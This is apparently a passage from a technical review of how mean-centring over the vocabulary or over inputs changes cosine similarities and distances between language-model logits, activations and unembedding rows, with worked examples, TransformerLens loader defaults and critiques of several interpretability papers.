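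The cosine also doesn't detect any change of temperature. Raising the temperature on the logits (4, 2, 0) until all three tokens are almost equally likely brings the KL divergence close to 0.66 nats, but the cosine is still 1. A study that compares predictions only by logit cosine would therefore miss most of what entropy neurons do.

Confidence can also change in ways that alter the direction of the logit vector. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group of neurons, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies and can lower the cosine, though the drop may be slight. For example, lowering only the top logit, from 4 to 3, reduces the top probability to 0.71, about as much as adding the unread component did, but the cosine is still 0.98.

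The logit distance combines the two kinds of change, and a standard identity separates them. For centred logit vectors $z$ and $z'$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\|z-z'\|^2=(\|z\|-\|z'\|)^2+2\,\|z\|\,\|z'\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term comes from a difference in length and the second from a difference in direction. The squared distance of 1.28 in the second row of the table comes entirely from the first term, and the 8 in the last row comes entirely from the second.

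The length of a logit vector indicates confidence only when the direction stays the same. After centring, (10, 10, 0) has length 8.16, almost three times that of (4, 2, 0). Yet softmax splits nearly all the probability equally between two tokens for (10, 10, 0), while it gives one token 87 per cent for (4, 2, 0).

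## How centring over the vocabulary changes reported similarities

The table above gives cosines between vocabulary-centred logits. Cosines between raw logits can have almost the opposite value. The logits (12, 11, 10) and (10, 11, 12) rank three tokens in opposite orders, and the first token has a probability of 0.665 under the first and 0.090 under the second. Yet their cosine is 361/365, or 0.989. Centring turns them into (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine is −1. Conversely, the logits (12, 11, 10) and (−8, −9, −10) give identical probabilities, but their raw cosine is −0.99.

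Let $m$ and $m'$ be the means of two logit vectors over the vocabulary, $s$ and $s'$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ their cosine after centring, which is also their correlation coefficient. The raw cosine is then

$$\cos(\ell,\ell')=\frac{\rho\,ss'+mm'}{\sqrt{(s^2+m^2)(s'^2+m'^2)}}$$

In the first example both means are 11 and both standard deviations are 0.82, so the means outweigh the difference in ranking. The vocabulary size cancels out of this formula, so a large vocabulary does not inflate the raw cosine the way it inflates the raw distance. The effect of the means depends on their size relative to the standard deviations. If each mean is three times its standard deviation, two uncorrelated sets of logits have a cosine of 0.9.

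### Ways of fixing the offset

Vocabulary centring is only one convention for fixing the common level of the logits. Another is to subtract the logit of a chosen reference token, so that this token always has a logit of zero. A third is to subtract the log-sum-exp, $\log\sum_t e^{\ell_t}$, which turns the logits into log-probabilities. Under each convention the distance is zero exactly when the two predictions are the same, but its size depends on the convention:

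| Subtracted from each vector | (2, 1, 0) becomes | (3, 1, −1) becomes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) | 1.41 |
| First token's logit | (0, −1, −2) | (0, −2, −4) | 2.24 |
| Log-sum-exp | (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41) | (−0.14, −2.14, −4.14) | 1.90 |

The mean always gives the smallest distance. To see why, let $\delta=\ell'-\ell$, with mean $\bar\delta$. Every convention subtracts one number from each logit vector, so it subtracts some constant $c$ from every entry of $\delta$. The squared distance is then

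$$\sum_t(\delta_t-c)^2=\sum_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)^2+V(\bar\delta-c)^2$$

because the cross term, $2(\bar\delta-c)\sum_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)$, is zero. The first sum does not depend on $c$. The last term is never negative, and it vanishes only when $c=\bar\delta$, which is the constant that mean-centring subtracts. In the example $\bar\delta$ is 0. Using the first token as the reference makes $c$ equal to 1, which raises the squared distance from 2 to 5. For log-probabilities $c$ is 0.74, and the squared distance is 3.62.

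All the logit vectors that give the same prediction lie on a line in the direction $\mathbf 1$, and different predictions correspond to parallel lines. Mean-centring gives the shortest distance between two of these lines, which is also the Aitchison distance between the predictions. The other conventions pick one point on each line and measure the distance between those points.

The conventions differ by less than a factor of two with three tokens, but they can differ by a factor of hundreds with a real vocabulary. Suppose a model with 50,257 tokens gives its top token a probability of 50 per cent, and an edit raises that token's logit by 2.2 and leaves the others alone. The token's probability rises to 90 per cent. The mean-centred distance is 2.2. The distance between the log-probabilities is 361, because every other token's log-probability falls by 1.6. The distance is 493 with the top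 token as the reference and 2.2 with any other token as the reference. All of these distances are correct, but a distance between log-probabilities mostly reflects the model's confidence, because a change in the top token's probability shifts tens of thousands of other entries together.

Log-probabilities are especially unsuitable for cosines. They are never positive, so the cosine between two vectors of them is never negative. It is 0.50 even for the two predictions that rank three tokens in opposite orders. In a large vocabulary it is usually close to 1, because the mean log-probability cannot exceed $-\log V$, or −10.8 for 50,257 tokens. If two sets of log-probabilities both have a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 3 and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.96. Subtracting the mean from each set solves this by giving the vocabulary-centred logits, but it requires the log-probabilities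 of all tokens, so it does not work with a service that returns only the few most probable ones.

The mean logit depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary. Most vocabularies contain tokens that hardly ever occurred in training, and some models pad the unembedding with rows that correspond to no token. Suppose the logits (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −1) gain a fourth, unused token with logits of −10 and −14. Its probability is below five in a million in both cases, yet the centred logit distance rises from 1.41 to 3.74. In general, adding a token to a vocabulary of $V$ tokens increases the squared distance by $g^2V/(V+1)$, where $g$ is the change in the new token's logit minus the mean change across the original tokens. When $V$ is large, one such token barely moves the mean but adds almost $g^2$ to the squared distance.

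A related mistake is to centre over the whole vocabulary and then compare only some of the tokens. In this example, subtracting the four-token means and then dropping the fourth token gives a distance of 2.24 between the remaining logits instead of 1.41. These logits still contain part of the offset, and only subtracting the mean over the three remaining tokens removes it.

### Cosines between token rows

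Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding, as in Kadav and colleagues' rewriting, leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the cosine between two tokens' rows. That cosine is often taken as a sign of how similarly the model treats the tokens, but this makes it unreliable. For example, if the rows for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.95, we can't conclude that this is why the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

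Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that the inference fails. For any two tokens with different rows $a$ and $b$, one can shift all the rows together so that the cosine between these two becomes exactly −1 or exactly 1, while every probability stays the same:

- Adding $-\tfrac12(a+b)$ to every row turns $a$ into $\tfrac12(a-b)$ and $b$ into $\tfrac12(b-a)$. These point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1.
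- Adding $-a+\tfrac12(b-a)$ turns $a$ into $\tfrac12(b-a)$ and $b$ into $\tfrac32(b-a)$. These point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1.

In Nielsen's example, two of the five labels have the unembedding rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to all five rows changes these two to (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) to all five original rows instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1. All three models assign the same label probabilities for every input.

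The cosine between two rows depends on the angle between them at the origin, so adding the same vector to every row can change it. The cosine becomes −1 if the shift puts the origin midway between the two rows and 1 if it puts the origin on the line through them but beyond either one, and other shifts give every value in between. A shift doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two rows, but Nielsen notes that multiplying all rows by a constant and dividing all states by it does.

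Vocabulary centring puts the origin at the mean row, which makes the cosine the same for every shifted version of a model. Nielsen shows that even this cosine does not determine which labels compete. One counterexample has five centred rows:

| Label | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1.4, −1) |
| 1 | (1.4, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.9, 0.3) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−0.9, −0.3) |

Labels 1 and 2 have a cosine of about −0.6, yet they can tie for the highest probability, as they do at the state (−0.7, 2.3), where each gets 36 per cent. Labels 2 and 4 have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability, because label 3 lies between them and has a higher logit whenever labels 2 and 4 have equal logits above those of labels 0 and 1. The same thing can happen when all rows have the same length. In a second example, with six centred rows of length 1, two labels with a cosine of −0.8 can tie for the highest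 probability, while two with a cosine of 0.8 cannot.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than Nielsen's advice not to explain probabilities by cosines. At the state (−1, 0), label 3 leads with 33 per cent, but labels 2 and 4 have 30 per cent each. Similar rows of similar length get similar logits, since the difference between the logits is at most the distance between the rows times the length of the state. The reverse inference fails, because two labels with dissimilar rows can still be likely together. The examples also have only two dimensions, where each label can share first place with at most two others. In hundreds of dimensions a token can have far more such neighbours, so a third token may less often keep two similar tokens from sharing first place. Nielsen does not test language models.

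Even after centring, one can multiply a column of the unembedding by a constant and divide the matching entries of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by it without changing the logits. This rescaling can change the angles between centred rows. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first column by ten turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. A reported cosine between rows therefore depends on whether the researchers folded $\gamma$ into the unembedding as well as on whether they centred it.

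### Why centring has to come before normalising

The effect of centring in a real model depends on how large the mean row is. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that the average cosine between a token's row and the mean row in GPT-2 Small was 0.518, and that centring reduced it to −0.005.

The first number implies that the average pair of tokens in GPT-2 Small has a raw cosine of at least 0.27, entirely because of a shared component that has no effect on predictions. The average cosine over all pairs of rows equals the squared length of the mean of the unit-length rows, and that mean has a length of at least 0.518.

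Yamagiwa and colleagues described attention heads by finding the tokens most associated with each one. Each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, so they projected every token's row onto that subspace and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection. In GPT-2 Small, rare tokens tend to have long rows, including many of its "glitch tokens", which hardly occurred in training, so these would rank high for almost any head. Across the 144 heads, the rank correlation between a row's length and the length of its projection averaged 0.73 for raw rows and 0.61 for centred ones. Scaling every row to length 1 before projecting it made these correlations weakly negative, at −0.39 and −0.15.

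The dot product $w_t\cdot\beta$ is the part of a token's logit that is the same for every text, so it always favours some tokens over others. Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted the scaled rows to preserve this ordering of tokens. The dot products before and after scaling were almost uncorrelated when they scaled the raw rows, but remained strongly correlated when they centred the rows first.

Scaling divides each row $w_t$ by its own norm. Before scaling, the mean row contributes the same amount, $\bar w\cdot\beta$, to every token's dot product, so it doesn't affect the prediction. After scaling, it contributes $\bar w\cdot\beta/\|w_t\|$, which varies from token to token. In GPT-2 Small this contribution is negative, since the cosine between $\bar w$ and $\beta$ is −0.43. It therefore lowers the scores of tokens with short rows more than those of tokens with long rows, which counteracts the advantage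 that common tokens had.

Centring the rows after scaling them to length 1 does not remove the effect of a component they share. For example, the rows (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1) share a second coordinate that the softmax ignores. Centring them gives (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), so the last two have a cosine of 1. If the rows are scaled to length 1 before their mean is subtracted, that cosine is 0.89. Scaling makes the second coordinate differ between rows, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it, and a different shared value would give a different cosine.

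The order of centring and scaling matters less for logit vectors. The mean is taken over the entries of a single vector, so scaling the vector changes the mean and every entry by the same factor. A cosine computed after both steps is therefore the same in either order, but a Euclidean distance can still differ.

### Centring by default in TransformerLens

Many interpretability researchers never choose whether to centre, because their software does it for them. TransformerLens is an open-source library that loads published language models and makes it easy to record and edit their internal states. Its original loader rewrites a model's weights unless the user turns this off. The reference page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, describes the default steps:

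- It folds $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the matrix that follows each LayerNorm.
- It removes the mean over coordinates from the weights that write to the residual stream, since LayerNorm would discard that mean anyway.
- It merges the constant terms of each layer's attention heads into one.
- It subtracts the mean row from the unembedding.

None of these steps changes the model's probabilities, but the last one changes its logits. The developers include it because some components add the same amount to every logit, and without this step they would seem important despite having no effect on the probabilities. Loading GPT-2 Small this way makes the mean row zero, apart from rounding errors, so the figure of 0.518 could not be reproduced.

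Other similarity measures also depend on these defaults. The composition score, an older measure of how strongly one attention head feeds into another, multiplies the two heads' matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the score changed substantially when they applied the library's processing to the weights, although this processing does not affect the model's predictions.

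The defaults also do not apply to every model. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* skips centring the unembedding for models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 4, because centring would change their predictions. The loader issues a warning and continues. A researcher who compares logit cosines across several models could therefore get centred values for most of them and raw values for the capped ones. For models that use RMSNorm, users should disable the part of the folding step that centres the weights, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

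### A study of ambiguous words

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used TransformerLens to study how models distinguish the senses of a word such as "bank". They paired sentences that use the same word in different senses. For each model, they used 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated senses and 86 to 94 pairs in which one sense grew out of the other, such as the two kinds of "mouse". At every layer, they applied a logit lens to the two states at the ambiguous word and computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the states, the cosine distance between the two logit vectors, and the KL divergence between the two predictions.

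The table gives means for the related senses in GPT-2 Small and medians for the unrelated senses in the other two models. Some KL divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues replaced all the divergences with ranks between 0 and 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | State cosine distance | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
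| | Logit cosine distance | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.410 |
| | KL divergence | 1.40 | 8.60 | 16.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | State cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Logit cosine distance | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | State cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Logit cosine distance | – | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

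In all three models, the states for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. The logits showed the same pattern as the states in Llama and Qwen, but kept moving apart in GPT-2. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a way that cosine similarity increasingly misses.

Scott and colleagues define the logit distances as cosine distances between the logits before the softmax and do not mention centring. However, they state that they used TransformerLens 2.1.6 with its default settings, so the unembedding was centred. The values in the table are therefore one minus the correlation between the two sets of logits. A reader who followed the paper's definition with another library would compute a different quantity.

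The difference could be large. If the two logit vectors have the same mean $m$ and the same standard deviation $s$, the formula for the raw cosine gives

$$\text{raw cosine distance}=\frac{\text{centred cosine distance}}{1+(m/s)^2}$$

Suppose that in GPT-2 Small the mean of the uncentred logits equalled their standard deviation in the middle layers and was three times their standard deviation in the late layers. The raw distance would then fall from 0.145 to 0.041, even though the centred distance rises from 0.290 to 0.410. The logits would seem to converge in GPT-2 too, which would remove the one exception to the pattern. These ratios are invented, and Scott and colleagues do not report the real ones. But because they centred the logits, a changing offset cannot explain the fall in Llama and Qwen.

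Centring does not change the KL divergence, but the final normalisation does. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each state by the unembedding and applying the softmax, without normalising in between. If they did leave the normalisation out, the logits would grow with the length of the residual stream, which increases with depth, and the predictions from late layers would be far too confident. Their results fit this explanation. A KL divergence of 16 nats means that tokens likely in one context are typically about nine million times less likely in the other, which is implausible for a model whose predictions are as uncertain as GPT-2 Small's. They also attribute the infinite values to nearly certain predictions from late layers. The omission would hardly affect cosine distances, which ignore length, so it could explain part of the contrast between converging states and diverging predictions.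 Repeating the measurement with the normalisation in place would show whether it does.

The choice of sentences is also a problem. One pair that all three models retained is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These models process text from left to right, so the state at "pen" depends only on the words up to that point. Those words are identical in both sentences, so all three distances should be exactly zero at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "bank" comes before "river", so the state at "bank" cannot reflect the river. The distances therefore partly measure differences in the preceding words rather than how well the model separates the senses.

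Scott and colleagues also swapped states between the two contexts of a pair, using a separate set of sentences. After swaps in late layers, 93 to 97 per cent of the ten most probable tokens matched those of the context that the state came from. This confirms that late states contain the information needed for the prediction, but the architecture nearly guarantees this result because few or no layers remain to change the outcome. The results from the middle layers are more informative, and swaps there produced an overlap of 56 to 79 per cent.

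### The default reversed

The library's default has since changed. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader in April 2026 that keeps the original weights, without folding or centring. In the migration guide for TransformerLens 3, the developers call this the biggest change in behaviour. The old loader still works and still centres, but they recommend the new one for new projects. Two researchers who compute a logit cosine with the same model, library and formula can now get different numbers if they use different loaders.

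One extra command, `enable_compatibility_mode()`, restores the old processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises using it for the logit lens and for attributing logits to components, and leaving it off when the logits have to match those of the original model. It also notes that centring the unembedding changes the logit lens output but never its top token, so checking only the top token would not reveal which setting a study used.

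Researchers can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean from each logit vector in their own analysis code. If the library has already centred the unembedding, the second subtraction changes nothing, so the cosine is the same with either loader. This also works for models that cap their logits, if the subtraction comes after the cap. It does not help with cosines between token rows, which still depend on whether the loader folded $\gamma$ into the unembedding.

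## How centring over inputs changes reported similarities

Subtracting each logit vector's mean removes the offset but leaves whatever the logits for different texts have in common. For example, common words get higher logits than rare ones for most texts, and the trained vector $\beta$ in the final normalisation adds the same vector to the logits for every text. These shared parts affect the cosine between two logit vectors but not the logit distance, because they cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other.

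Take the logits (7, −2, −5) and (5, 2, −7) for two texts. The entries of each vector already average zero, and the cosine between the vectors is 66/78, or 0.85. Suppose the average logit vector over a large set of texts is (6, 0, −6). Subtracting it leaves (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), whose cosine is −1. The logit distance is 4.90 before and after the subtraction.

Both cosines are valid. The model gives the first token a probability of 99.99 per cent after one text and 95 per cent after the other, and the KL divergence between the predictions is only 0.05 nats. The uncentred cosine of 0.85 reflects this agreement. The centred cosine of −1 reflects how the two predictions differ from the average, with the second token less likely than usual after the first text and more likely than usual after the second. The uncentred cosine suits the question of whether two texts lead to similar predictions,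 and the centred cosine suits the question of what the model does differently with each text.

How much the shared part matters depends on its length. Write each vector as a shared part of length $a$ plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length $b$. If the cosine between two of these individual parts is $\rho$, the cosine between the full vectors is

$$\frac{a^2+\rho\,b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

In the example, $a^2$ is 72, $b^2$ is 6 and $\rho$ is −1. When the shared part is three times as long as the individual parts, the full cosine cannot fall below 0.8, however different the texts are.

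A model's internal states, or activations, often have an even larger shared part. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine between random pairs of these states in 21 language models. In the layers where languages overlapped most, the average was between 0.86 and 0.99. By the formula above, an average of 0.99 would mean that the shared part is about ten times as long as the individual parts.

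### Row means, column means and linear CKA

Suppose the logits are in a table with one row per text and one column per token. Vocabulary centring subtracts each row's mean, and input centring subtracts each column's mean. Doing both is called double centring, and the order makes no difference. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that vocabulary centring turns logits and log-probabilities into the same vector, so double centring gives the same result for both.

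Linear CKA, a similarity measure that Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes only the column means. It compares two sets of vectors for the same texts, such as the states of two models. After subtracting the mean over texts from every column of both tables, let $G_{ij}$ be the dot product of the first model's vectors for texts $i$ and $j$, and $H_{ij}$ the same for the second model. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two sets of dot products:

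$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is therefore high when the two models place the same texts close together, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

CKA centres each token's logits over the inputs but does not subtract each input's mean logit, so it can report a difference between two models that make identical predictions. Suppose a model gives two texts the logits (1, 0, −1) and two others (−1, 0, 1). A second model has the same logits, except that it adds 1 to all three for one text in each pair and subtracts 1 from all three for the other. The softmax cancels these offsets, so the predictions are the same. In both models, each token's logits already average zero over the four texts, so CKA's centring changes nothing, and the CKA between the models is 0.55 instead of 1. Applying CKA to logits therefore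 requires centring them over the vocabulary first.

Input centring also leaves differences in variance between directions unchanged. Holmström and colleagues found that CKA barely distinguished their 21 models, with scores between 0.58 and 0.73. Uneven variance is a likelier cause than the shared direction they say inflates CKA, because the formula they give subtracts column means, which removes any component that all sentences share. In many of these models, two directions accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in some layers even after centring, and CKA gives such directions most of the weight.

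### Double centring in maps of language models

Double centring is also used to compare whole models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) applies it to a table of log-probabilities with a row for each of 1,018 models and a column for each of 10,000 short passages. Each entry is the log-probability of a whole passage, summed over its tokens, so the rows are not vectors of logits or activations.

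The row mean is a model's average log-probability, which measures how well it predicts the passages overall. Once the row means are gone, the column mean shows how predictable a passage is for the average model, compared with other passages. Removing it subtracts the same vector from every model, so the distances between models stay the same, although the cosines change. Removing the row means does change the distances. If $\ell_i$ is model $i$'s row, $\bar\ell_i$ its mean and $q_i$ the row after double centring, then for $N$ passages

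$$\|\ell_i-\ell_j\|^2=\|q_i-q_j\|^2+N(\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j)^2$$

The relation between raw and passage-centred log-probability distance has the same form as the relation between raw and vocabulary-centred logit distance. However, centring over passages removes each model's average log-probability, which measures how well the model predicts the passages, whereas vocabulary centring removes only a common logit offset that the softmax ignores.

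It is removed because $\|q_i-q_j\|^2/2N$ then approximates the KL divergence between the two models, provided both are close to the distribution that produced the passages. Like the Fisher term, this is half a variance, but over passages instead of tokens. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies the same method to models during training and to quantised models, and rescales the table so that squared distances are in bits per byte.

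Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extended the method to responses $y$ to prompts $x$ and worked out exactly what each kind of centring removes. Let $r$ be the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a response. Then

$$\mathbb E[r^2]=\mathrm{Var}(r)+(\mathbb E\,r)^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb E[r\mid x]\bigr)$$

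Without centring, the average squared difference is $\mathbb E[r^2]$. Subtracting each model's overall mean reduces it to $\mathrm{Var}(r)$. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt leaves only the average within-prompt variance of $r$, and requires at least two responses per prompt.

For nearly identical models, all three quantities are almost equal, because probabilities must add up to one. If $d$ is the log of the ratio between a model's probability and the true one, the mean of $e^d$ under the true distribution is 1. Expanding the exponential shows that the mean of $d$ is about $-\tfrac12\mathbb E[d^2]$, so the squared mean is negligible when $d$ is small. If $d$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared mean is exactly $\sigma^2/4$ times the variance, which is 0.25 per cent of the variance at $\sigma=0.1$ but 100 per cent at $\sigma=2$.

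Real models are often much further apart. On the first map, the estimated KL divergence between the base and chat versions of DeepSeek's 7B model is 245 nats per passage, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 in the log-probability difference. At such distances, centring can matter a great deal. Oyama and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B has an average log-probability of −188.5 on responses from the Tulu 3 training data, while Teleut-7b, a version of it trained on Tulu 3, has −145.2. This gap is the overall improvement from training, and subtracting each model's mean removes its square, about 1,870, from their average squared difference.

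Both papers use centred vectors to estimate KL divergence but uncentred vectors for most or all of the maps they plot. Two models with a small estimated KL divergence can therefore appear far apart on a map because one predicts the texts better overall.

### How far cosines fall

The largest published changes come from cosines between averages. Averaging many vectors shrinks what is particular to each one but keeps what they share.

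In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used k-means to cluster activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, then compared the cluster means. The average cosine similarity between the means was 0.362 before they centred the activations and 0.002 after. For activations from DINOv2, a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

Brzozowski and Chung examined a claim that one type of sparse autoencoder learns nearly the same features every time it is trained. Researchers usually test this by computing cosines between the features from two training runs. This type keeps its features close to centroids of the activations, so a large component shared by the centroids makes any two runs look alike. Fel and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, wrote that they had standardised the activations, which would have removed the shared component. Brzozowski and Chung found neither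 standardisation nor centring in the public code.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) reports a similar drop for text embeddings. Kopteva repeatedly sampled up to 750 posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and split each sample into three groups by age. A separate small model, MiniLM, embedded each post, so the vectors are neither logits nor the agents' own activations. The average vector of an age group had a cosine of about 0.96 with that of the same group in the next sample, typically taken 5.7 hours later. Subtracting the mean over all samples lowered the cosine to between 0.36 and 0.39. Using separate means for April and May, or removing a linear trend from every coordinate, lowered it further, to between 0.26 and 0.32.

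The raw figure suggests that the agents' posts hardly change in six hours, but the centred figures suggest that most of what distinguishes one sample from the average has disappeared by the next sample. The choice between the centred figures depends on whether a slow drift over two months should count as change.

### A cosine that arithmetic fixes in advance

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centred the vectors for every metric they reported, because a common direction and a few large coordinates can otherwise dominate the comparison. But centring also forces the vectors to sum to zero, which can determine their average cosine regardless of the data.

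Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives a short proof. Let $v_1,\dots,v_K$ be the vectors after subtracting their mean. Since they add up to zero,

$$0=\Bigl\|\sum_k v_k\Bigr\|^2=\sum_k\|v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\ne k}v_j\cdot v_k$$

If every vector has length $b$, the first sum is $Kb^2$, so the $K(K-1)$ dot products in the second sum add up to $-Kb^2$. Dividing by their number and by $b^2$ gives

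$$\text{mean cosine}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If K vectors have equal length after centring, their mean pairwise cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, whatever the model has learned. For example, four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron all have a cosine of −1/3 with one another. Two identical vectors pointing left and two of the same length pointing right have pairwise cosines of 1 or −1, which also average −1/3. When the lengths differ, the mean cosine is no longer fixed, but the mean dot product is still exactly $-1/(K-1)$ times the mean squared length.

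Abrahao once took an average cosine near $-1/(K-1)$ as evidence that language models arrange categories of tokens symmetrically, but withdrew that claim after finding the identity. Abrahao now recommends looking at how widely the individual cosines spread around their average. In the example, the spread is zero for the tetrahedron and large for the two opposite pairs.

When two different vectors are centred on their own mean, their cosine is always −1. The −1 in the opening example is informative only because (6, 0, −6) was the mean over a large set of texts rather than just those two. For three vectors with equal lengths after centring, the average cosine is −1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. Kopteva found an average angle of 120.0 degrees between the three age groups after centring them within each sample, and correctly treated it as a consequence of the method.

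After centring, the average cosine between many vectors is close to zero. Brzozowski and Chung regard their centred average of 0.002 as consistent with centroids that spread evenly in all directions, but tight clusters could give the same figure. The drop from 0.362 shows how much the centroids' shared component had inflated the average cosine.

### When the overall mean is the wrong one to subtract

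Centring can also improve an overall score while making the relevant comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups as similar when their members give similar answers in surveys. Robbani gave the model descriptions of 169 groups, each defined by two attributes such as age and political party, and recorded its activations at the last token. Robbani then computed the rank correlation between the cosine distances of these activations and the distances between the groups' survey answers. The table gives the results for layer 17.

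| Pairs of groups | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The shared part was large, with the mean activation 95 per cent as long as the average individual activation. Removing this part raised the correlation over all pairs by more than half but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group that Robbani checked. The all-pairs correlation includes pairs of different types, such as an age-and-party group and a race-and-religion group, whose descriptions name different attributes. Robbani concluded that centring had only brought the types onto a common scale, and did not adopt it.

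The results give more reason to distrust the pooled gain than to reject centring. The falls within types are small, and one of the three correlations was already close to zero before centring. Subtracting the mean over all 169 groups also leaves the age-and-party groups sharing the difference between their own mean and the overall one, which can distort the cosines between them. Subtracting a separate mean for each type would test whether this explains the falls.

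The effect of centring can also depend on whether the states compared represent tokens or sentences. Holmström and colleagues tested ILO, a measure that finds each hidden state's five nearest neighbours by cosine and scores how often they come from other languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean state over all tokens and languages changed the highest score across layers by at most 0.010 in any of the 21 models. When they used one averaged state per sentence instead, centring changed that score by up to 0.127, and by 0.043 on average. The effect is probably larger because averaging over a sentence shrinks the differences between its tokens but leaves the part they share unchanged. Neighbours by Euclidean distance would have stayed the same in both cases, because subtracting one vector from every state doesn't change the distances between them.

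Another mistake is to centre only one side of a comparison. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tests linear probes that predict numerical properties of text from activations. For three properties whose averages were far from zero, centring the activations but not the targets gave $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, values from −1.57 to −2.75, which is worse than always guessing the average. The shared part of the activations had been acting as a constant term, and without it the probes could not match the targets' average. Centring the targets as well made $R^2$ positive again. For one property, the correlation between predictions and targets was above 0.9 whether or not the targets were centred, so the correlation alone would not have shown the problem.

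### What a paper has to state

The cosine between centred vectors depends on which texts contribute to the mean, so a report must identify those texts for the cosine to be reproducible. If the mean in the opening example is taken over only the two texts and a third with logits (0, 0, 0), for which all tokens are equally likely, the mean is (4, 0, −4) and the cosine between the first two texts is 0.14 instead of −1.

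A reader who wants to recompute a similarity needs to know:

- **The vectors.** They may be logits, log-probabilities, activations or embeddings from another model. For activations, the layer and token position matter, as does any averaging over a sentence or cluster.
- **The means.** A paper should say whether it subtracted the mean over the vocabulary, over inputs or both, and whether it treated both sides of the comparison alike.
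- **The inputs behind the mean.** This includes their number, any weights, and whether each group, month or prompt had its own mean.
- **The order of steps.** As with token rows, it matters whether scaling to length 1 comes before or after subtracting the mean over inputs.

The uncentred figure is also worth reporting because it shows how much of the similarity came from the shared part. Holmström and colleagues also recommend giving the average cosine between random pairs and the number of directions that hold most of the variance. A one-line description such as "cosine between vocabulary-centred logits at the last token, minus their mean over these 10,000 passages" is enough to recompute the number, given the model and the list of passages.
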